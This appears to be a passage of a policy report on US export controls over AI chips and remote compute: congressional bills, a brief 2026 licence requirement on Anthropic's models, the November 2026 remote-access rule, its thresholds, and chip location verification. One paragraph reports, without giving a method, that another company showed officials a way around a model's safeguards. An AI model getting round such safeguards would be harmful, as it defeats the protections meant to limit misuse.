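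Both bills also exclude people who are in the same place as the item. The four engineers who carried their hard drives to Malaysia could have started the training run from inside the data centre, and their employer might have argued that nobody had used the chips remotely. A court might not accept that argument, but a definition based on who controls the work would avoid it.

### Servers, platforms or finished software

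IAPS wants the Senate bill to cover platform as a service (PaaS) as well as IaaS. The wording IAPS proposes includes any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the bill limited to items on the Commerce Control List. Otherwise, BIS would also have authority over remote use of EAR99 items, which include most ordinary commercial goods and software.

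The table applies the three versions to different ways a Chinese company might use American technology. "Yes" means BIS could write a rule restricting the use, not that it would.

| Use | Senate text | With IAPS's change | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting servers with B200s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a managed platform that runs on B200s | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an American company's model on that company's platform | No | Probably | Probably |
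| Putting questions to a finished American model | No | Probably not | Apparently |
| Using listed chip-design software online | No | No | Apparently |

The third row is the hard case. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer is training a model on controlled chips, which worries the bill's supporters, but may only be teaching a chatbot the names of a shop's products. If BIS gets authority over such services, it will need to set a threshold based on how much computing they use.

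The House text appears to cover software as a service (SaaS), so BIS could use it to control access to American AI models in two ways. It could list the model itself as a controlled item, or it could base the control on the chips that calculate each answer. Under the second approach, someone in Paris who asks an American chatbot for a recipe is briefly using a controlled chip over a network. Congress surely doesn't want BIS to require a license for that, but the House definition is broad enough that BIS would largely decide the limits.

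IAPS worries about giving the government such broad power over ordinary software, but doesn't think Congress should necessarily leave SaaS out of the bill. It suggests Congress could use the bill to define what BIS may and may not do about AI models, so that officials have less reason to stretch other laws.

The House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, is still with the Senate Banking Committee. Its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, with Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* in September 2025 and Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in June 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three chip bills in the House's defence bill as of 8 December, but not the Remote Access Security Act. The Act may be in the Senate's version. In IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control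 law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks says that an export-control measure of McCormick's is "baked into" the Senate bill, but he does not name the measure.

The November 2026 rule restricts many foreign rentals under BIS's existing powers, so the Act is now less urgent. But the Act would also give BIS authority over chips in American data centres that customers use from abroad.

### The licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5

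In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if it already had power over access to AI models. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately.

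The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

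On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says users had access again on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

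Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the rule against exports for military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign national.

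It is also doubtful that using a model involves an export. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as an item, but they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. An answer goes to the customer, and it might count as technology if it contained, for example, instructions for developing controlled hacking software. BIS's 2014 remark that cloud use may involve an export of technology gives this some support. But this argument supports licensing only certain answers, and Anthropic had to stop all of them.

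To treat access itself as an export, the government would have to argue that letting someone use a model releases the technology inside it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might base that argument on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers, and finds the argument weak. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because a rival could use them for distillation. This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States, but for users abroad the bigger obstacle to the government's case is the 2014 opinion, in which BIS held that they could use software on an American server without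 anyone exporting it.

Mayer Brown points out that the three advisory opinions were still on BIS's website in June, and that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act on the assumption that BIS needed new authority. If using a model remotely had always been an export, BIS's 17 years of treating server rental as a service would be hard to explain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

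Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

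## The November 2026 rule on remote access

The dispute over Anthropic's models did not settle whether using a computer remotely from another country can be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided that question in the rule it published on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. The rule also requires a licence to ship such chips to five countries, even if no Chinese company will use them.

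### A condition on the use of the chip

The first part is § 744.24, a new section of the Export Administration Regulations. Like the rest of export law, it regulates the export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item. Renting out computing power is still not an export, but anyone supplying a chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that serves restricted companies on a large scale.

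Export law has long included controls of this kind, called end-use controls. A manufacturer may be free to ship a corrosion-resistant pump to a dairy but need a licence to ship the same pump to a nerve gas factory. Under the new rule, a server maker can send B200s to Osaka without a licence if they are for a Japanese bank, but needs one if it knows they are for Tencent.

The rule therefore governs access by requiring whoever possesses the chips to control who uses them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the position BIS took in its earlier opinions on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

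Section 744.24 applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, so it covers managed training platforms as well as bare servers. This is an advantage over the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, which covers only infrastructure services. Under the section, however, BIS has no authority over a rental if nobody has exported or transferred the chip.

BIS can apply the rule to companies that never deal with an American seller. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and an Indonesian operator might buy them from a Malaysian reseller. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope for advanced computing items. Foreign companies also can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content, so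 a controlled chip remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server.

### Which chips, which customers and what the supplier knows

The control covers the chips listed under 3A090, including the H100, H200 and B200, and the computers that contain them, listed under 4A090. It also covers related products that are classified differently because they use encryption, along with the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

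The rule determines which customers are restricted by using the headquarters test that BIS has applied to buyers of advanced chips since 2023. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of its existing controls. The data centre's location and nationality do not affect which customers are restricted.

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppose a server maker sells 100 servers, containing 800 B200s, to an Australian operator that has not yet found a tenant. If the server maker has no reason to expect a Chinese tenant, it needs no licence. If it found the Chinese tenant itself, as Aivres did for Indosat in Jakarta, it plainly has knowledge.

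Many sales will fall between these two cases. Datasection described its customer to shareholders only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. A supplier given the same description would probably have to ask for the customer's name to meet the rule's due-diligence requirement.

BIS will review licence applications for remote access case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy the chips. The rule therefore treats renting and owning more alike than before, but still favours renting. If a Shanghai company wants 1,000 B200s in Osaka, BIS will normally refuse to let its Japanese subsidiary own them, but might let a Japanese operator rent them to the company. BIS could attach conditions to that licence, such as a limit on capacity or a duty to report on the tenant, which would give it some of the control that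 supporters of renting have promised.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The licence requirement begins when a data centre provides restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. To calculate the aggregate, the export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile tell licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip. The number of identical chips that reaches the threshold is therefore

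$$N = \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{\text{TPP of one chip}}$$

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. An operator could devote up to 41 eight-chip B200 servers to Chinese customers without a licence.

For both chips, 12 million TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that peak, the computing done in 90 days is

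$$(7.5 \times 10^{17}) \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about 70% of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. The whole run would take about 127 days. The table compares this with the two larger clusters from the earlier calculations.

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of threshold | FLOP in 90 days | Runs of DeepSeek-V3's size in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
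| 760 H100s or 333 B200s | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.7 |
| 2,300 B200s | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 |
| 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 32 |

A company that stays below the threshold can therefore train a model of 2024 standard in about four months. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take it more than 50 years. The threshold seems high enough to spare universities and small companies and low enough to stop the leases that alarmed US officials, all of which are several times its size.

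The measure is stricter for some chips than others because BIS counts the highest figure when a chip's TPP differs between number formats. Nvidia made the B300 unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000, so around 220 of them reach the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, those 220 chips are only about two-thirds as fast as 333 B200s.

BIS also intends the rule to limit the running of advanced models, but the threshold is looser for this purpose. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. At a tenth of its peak performance, a cluster at the threshold could produce about a million tokens per second from a model like DeepSeek-V3, enough to serve 20,000 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. That would support a sizable business, though not one as large as ByteDance's.

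### One customer or all of them together

The rule's effect depends heavily on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data centre together. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". The rule's introduction uses both wordings. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 B200s in the same building, each has 7.2 million TPP, but together they have 21.6 million.

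Morrison Foerster ties the threshold to access at a data centre, which suggests that all three customers count together. That is the safer assumption for an operator until BIS clarifies the point. Counting customers together would also stop a Chinese company from avoiding the threshold by dividing a cluster among several shell companies in the same building.

Operators must also add up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could put 300 B200s in each of ten buildings, connect them and claim that each building was below the threshold.

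Together, the two provisions could require a large cloud company to get a licence even though none of its Chinese customers could train anything of interest to BIS. Such a company's sites are usually linked, and it may have a thousand Chinese customers that each rent a single H100, for a total of 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted companies from the rest, and to raise the issue in comments to BIS.

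### New tenants, existing tenants and recommender systems

The rule also covers an operator that finds a Chinese tenant long after buying the chips, by treating the change in use as a transfer within the country. In the Australian example, the server maker's sale needed no licence. But if the operator later leases the 800 B200s to a Hangzhou company, the operator needs one, even though the servers don't move. Someone who bought the servers second-hand would also need a licence for such a lease.

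Existing leases are harder to fit into this scheme. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and began leasing them to its tenant last year, there is no new shipment or use. BIS nevertheless requires data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". That threat concerns future purchases, which suggests BIS is less sure of its power over chips already in place.

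The threat can still hurt an operator that has no plans to grow, because replacement chips are also exports. But the deadline is tight even for a willing operator. A 1995 executive order gives US agencies up to 90 days to resolve most licence applications, so an operator that applied in December might not have an answer by February.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could benefit ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and some companies now build them from similar neural networks. A tenant could lease 5,000 B200s to recommend videos and then train a chatbot on them at night. This change of use would require a licence, but the operator would have to notice the change.

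### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule covers physical possession of chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, in any quantity and whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced. A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

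BIS describes the risk in these five countries in two ways. Stan quotes "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", while *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) quotes an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The difference could matter to a buyer in Jakarta, because good security might be enough to get a licence if the risk is only higher than normal, whereas an unacceptable risk sounds like grounds for refusal.

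Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, provided the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption makes some sense because Washington has more power over Microsoft, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in countries that want their own data-centre industries.

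The exemption applies only to the country licences, so an American company that serves restricted customers above the threshold from a foreign data centre still needs a licence under § 744.24. The next table shows how the two parts would apply to four known or reported rentals if the chips were supplied today.

| Rental | Multiple of threshold | Licence because of the customer | Licence because of the country |
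|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2,304 Blackwells | About 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Reportedly Tencent in Osaka, 5,000 B200s | 15 | Yes | No |
| ByteDance in Johor, run by Oracle | Not public | Yes, if above the threshold and not for recommendations | No, because Oracle is American |
| ByteDance in the United States, about 60,000 Blackwells | About 180 | No | No |

The rule also makes it harder for a restricted company to have its own AI chips made abroad. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has given designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this change, a Chinese company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could order its own chips from TSMC through a design firm in Singapore.

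### Chips inside the United States

The largest cluster in the table needs no licence because the chips never leave the United States. Rogelberg writes that Chinese companies can use such chips by renting them from American cloud companies or by building their own campuses through subsidiaries. In the second case the subsidiary owns the chips, but the distinction between access and possession still makes no difference under export law.

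A defender of the rule could reply that these data centres supply only about 13% of China's remote access, and that some of their work is unrelated to Chinese AI. ByteDance, for example, still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, which needs computing power to serve American users. The US government can also monitor and stop these rentals more easily than rentals in Jakarta.

The reply is reasonable for the amount of computing involved now but less so for future amounts, because the rule doesn't limit how many displaced tenants can move to American data centres. BIS can't fix this by lowering the threshold or adding countries. Congress would have to give it new authority, or the government would have to use other powers, such as the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal on customer checks.

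### Small clusters and hidden owners

A Chinese company could also rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it access to 3,000 chips without any operator passing the threshold. It couldn't easily use them as one cluster for pre-training, but it could use them to run experiments, serve users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

BIS might argue that the tenant had turned the ten sites into linked data centres by connecting them with its own software. But each operator would see only a small customer and would not know about the other nine sites. To detect the arrangement, BIS would need a way to compare customer lists across operators and countries. A lower threshold would make the company use more operators, but would also bring many more harmless customers under the rule.

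Hidden ownership is a problem at any size. Exporters and data centres must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 40% of a Singaporean start-up and its Singaporean founder owns the rest. The operator has to find out about the investor, but the start-up may not count as restricted. The operator would then have to judge whether the stake is a harmless investment or a sign that someone in China controls the company.

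Some of these cases would have been helped by a separate rule that applied the controls on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned affiliates, but BIS suspended it in 2025 as part of the truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. For advanced chips, the suspension matters more when a blacklisted company's affiliate has its ultimate parent outside China, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries with a Chinese ultimate parent.

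### Claims about earlier rentals

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave restricted companies remote access. An operator could dispute those claims by citing BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, on which the industry had relied for years. BIS could reply that those opinions never excused a supplier that knew of a military end use or a hidden Chinese parent company. The operator has the better argument if it is independent and the rental was an ordinary commercial one.

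These claims may also discourage operators from applying for licences. An application under the 90-day provision would show BIS who the tenant is and how much it rents. An operator that fears BIS will treat the old lease as a violation may instead end the lease quietly or hope that nobody notices. BIS would learn more if it promised not to penalise ordinary past rentals that operators disclosed, while keeping the right to pursue cases involving a hidden military user or diverted chips.

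### Who wrote the rule and who has to enforce it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had written the rule and ordered its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The Commerce Department had shelved its own drafts earlier in the year, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the department was slow to act. The rule's unusual authorship may therefore mean that others in the administration had lost patience.

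The lack of earlier consultation probably does not make the rule invalid, because BIS issued it under its own legal authority and export-control law lets BIS put rules into force without first asking for comments. The practical concerns are that BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret definitions that other departments wrote, and that companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on a rule that already binds them. Earlier consultation might have settled whether the threshold applies to each customer.

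Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, the cost to companies and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule. Brazil is the most surprising country on the list, because the best-known cases of suspected diversion involve Southeast Asia. The costs will fall mostly on operators and suppliers that have no Chinese customers, because they have to investigate every large customer to confirm that.

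It's hard to predict how many applications BIS will receive, but a small change can produce many. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) cites a BIS estimate that removing special status from three foreign-owned chip companies in China would lead to about 1,000 extra applications a year. The comparison is loose because chip factories order many more kinds of goods than data centres do, but the new rule affects every non-American buyer of advanced chips in five countries and large hosts of Chinese companies everywhere else.

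BIS has tried to make host governments help enforce the rule. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. It also threatens to blacklist their companies. A small country that depends on trade with the United States will take these threats seriously. They are less credible against Japan or Australia, whose help the United States needs with other controls on China, yet two of the largest reported rentals were for data centres in those two countries.

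### Responses up to December 2026

Singapore responded on the day BIS released the rule. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson defended the country's rule of law and rejected the use of companies' "association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details with US authorities. The spokesperson accepted the aim of stopping evasion but did not endorse the licence requirement.

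Nvidia's first reported response, blocking AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, went further than the rule requires. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cites Financial Times sources who said that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Until they do, lawful buyers in these countries may have to wait along with suspicious ones. The delay could shrink once suppliers have set up their checks and reports, because the rule provides for licences and exempts American-owned companies.

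The cloud companies would gain more from a narrow reading of the threshold than from openly fighting the principle. An American company such as Oracle keeps its easier access to chips in Southeast Asia, but may need permission to keep its largest Chinese customers there. Unlike Indosat, it could also offer those customers space in the United States, where § 744.24 doesn't apply.

SemiAnalysis does not appear to expect the rentals to disappear. According to Rogelberg, it published a forecast about two weeks after the rule took effect that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. That could happen if BIS grants many licences, if Chinese companies move to American sites or if operators evade the rule. But the forecast counts leased data centres, and a Chinese company could fill some of them with chips that the rule does not cover.

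Most of the bills that might follow up the rule were under discussion in Congress before it appeared. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four: the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Only the first is mainly about rentals, while the others deal with chip location, chipmaking equipment and sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

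## Checking where chips are, who uses them and for what

To enforce its controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may need to find out where a chip is, who uses it and for what. BIS can often learn one of these without learning much about the others. For example, a server in Johor can be in the rack named on its export papers, with every serial number correct, while a company in Hangzhou trains a model on it.

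Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar point about a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The article uses this to argue against tracking chips at all, but the example only shows that tracking can't police rentals. If the same chip is found in Shenzhen without a licence, someone has broken the law, whoever is using it.

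| Control | Location | User | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending chips to China | Essential | Matters at the sale, because the buyer may be a front company | Seldom matters |
| Ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Helps little | Essential | Seldom matters |
| Limit on remote access | Confirms that the operator still has its chips | Essential for as long as the rental lasts | How much capacity the customer has, and whether an exemption applies |
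| Ban on military use | Helps little | Helps | Essential |

### Inspections and return requests

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at a site before they can check whether the chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the operator first hand over its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers. Because of the replica servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to check that the machines work and that nobody has tampered with the labels. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the cryptographic key inside it.

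The sample can be fairly small. If a share *d* of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

$$1 - (1 - d)^{n}$$

If a tenth of the chips in a building are missing, an inspector who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of detecting it. If only one in a hundred is missing, the same chance requires checking 230. These numbers barely depend on how many chips the building holds, so the main expense is getting the inspector there.

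Video is cheaper. An operator can install fixed cameras or have staff carry a camera around while an auditor tells them where to go. But software can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor has to give unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose having owners send in chips for inspection, so that inspectors wouldn't have to travel. BIS would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip secretly in China would probably arrive late or not at all.

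They argue that this would add little to the normal work of replacing faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 5,000 chips would replace 22 or 23 a year. The 22 requests that would probably reveal a 10% shortfall would double that number, and 230 requests would be ten times the normal number. The burden is therefore small only if BIS aims to catch just large diversions.

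Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, are less impressed by this method. They judged methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed signals passed all four tests. Mail-in inspections, which resemble return requests, fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests highly but accept that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

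### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based verification uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and come back. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server checks the signature and the elapsed time. Each message has to be new, or someone could record a reply and play it back later.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 1,600 kilometres in both directions, so the chip is no farther away than

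$$\frac{200 \times 8}{2} = 800\ \text{km}$$

The chip is probably much nearer than the maximum distance implied by its reply time, because it needs time to sign the reply and cables rarely run straight. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the possible area larger. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that an unusually large area would itself be a warning sign.

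A cautious regulator would allow for radio links and newer kinds of fibre, which carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. An 8-millisecond reply would then place a chip within 1,200 kilometres of the server. That is still enough to show that a chip in Johor is not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Any chip that replies to a server in Singapore in less than about 13 milliseconds must be outside China.

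Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi rather than China is much harder, because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the border. A server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond, and the chip might take longer than that just to sign it. The method therefore works better for Malaysia and Singapore, where US officials most suspect diversion, than for China's immediate neighbours.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing a chip's replies, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also considers the delay in a reply harder to falsify. Timing a reply doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

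The method can't locate a chip that is switched off or in a crate, so diversion during shipping goes unnoticed until the chip fails to report. A capable adversary might also get around it by interfering with the network, taking over a landmark server or extracting a chip's key. More landmark servers and a register of where each chip belongs would make these attacks harder but wouldn't rule them out.

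Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At the price Datasection paid for its B200s in Osaka, $12.5 million would buy about 230 chips. The Georgetown researchers compared timed signals with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. But a simulation can't establish how many smugglers would learn to defeat the system. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the method would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Inspectors would still have to follow up the leads.

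### Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that an early version of the timing method has worked on the H100, and that Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips, using servers that Nvidia runs. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool with which customers can monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. (A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specialises in AI chips.)

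The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. King estimates that even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the computing power that American designers sold from 2022 to 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't apply to buyers that say they won't rent out their chips, and a false end user can make that claim.

Some sellers would accept more monitoring if it got them licences faster. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would promise to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if this helped his customers get approved.

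A chip designer running the servers that check chip locations might be reluctant to report chips it finds in China, because their users may be good customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. It also recommends that a single organisation track where each chip is supposed to be, even after resale. Otherwise the first buyer could say it was no longer responsible for the chip, and the second might never report.

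### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the bill in March 2026.

That version leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. The text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and "periodic on-site audits" would count. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" visits could give an operator time to move things. The objection is sensible, but the wording still allows unannounced visits.

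Nvidia has said it wants no kill switches in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill of the same name, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism. The bill would therefore help officials find diverted chips but not let them switch the chips off.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own people told him privately that they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Foster's account is the only evidence of the conversations, but Nvidia has since decided to make a location tool compulsory for some customers,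 which makes "infeasible" hard to defend.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for it in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House text released on 8 December includes the Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the text that week, and AIAIAI.FYI cites a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the new controls.

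### Who the customer is

Before a sale, exporters usually collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the names of directors, the location of the chips, and every owner up to the people who ultimately benefit, with each owner's percentage. The exporter would then compare these names with the government's blacklists, probably using commercial software, which can only find connections that are in its data.

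Alibaba's reported arrangement in Malaysia shows where a search for a customer's owners can stall. Singapore's company register lists shareholders, so a seller could trace the shell company there to its Cayman Islands parent for a small fee. But Cayman shareholder lists are not public, so the seller could not trace the ownership as far as Alibaba from public records. The seller would have to ask the customer for proof of ownership and treat a refusal as a red flag.

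Researchers can sometimes find out more about a buyer. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to work out who was behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. By then the company had the chips and was already under US scrutiny. A seller has to find this out before shipping, without an import history.

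The seller also gets most of its information when it makes the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 1,000 B200s in January and a Chinese group takes it over in June. The exporter may hear nothing until the company orders spare parts. A cloud provider keeps dealing with its customer. It sends monthly invoices, sees which bank account pays them, resets passwords and answers support requests. If the customer's owner changes, the provider has many chances to notice and can ask for new documents.

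As a partial remedy for exporters, CNAS (2025) proposed a duty to notify BIS whenever controlled chips are re-exported or change owners. Honest owners would comply, which would at least narrow the search. Fleet Intelligence could also help a seller keep track of its machines, but it is designed to report on the chips, so a seller needs other evidence to learn who rents them.

A cloud provider may also not know who is using its chips, since several organisations can share one account. If the customer resells capacity, the provider's records may contain only the reseller's name. An operator that leases a whole building to one tenant invoices the same company for five years and learns very little from this about who uses the chips or for what. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that if BIS wrote rules under the Remote Access Security Act, providers would have to verify end users as well as buyers.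 The due diligence that the November 2026 rule requires partly does this, and Nvidia now supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

Someone also has to verify that the checks took place. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review them and that BIS automatically compare the resulting reports with its shipping records. BIS would then see if a customer had bought more than a set number of chips without a report. This works well against careless exporters but does little against those that file reports based on false documents.

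All this delays honest customers. Rudometkin told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### What the customer does

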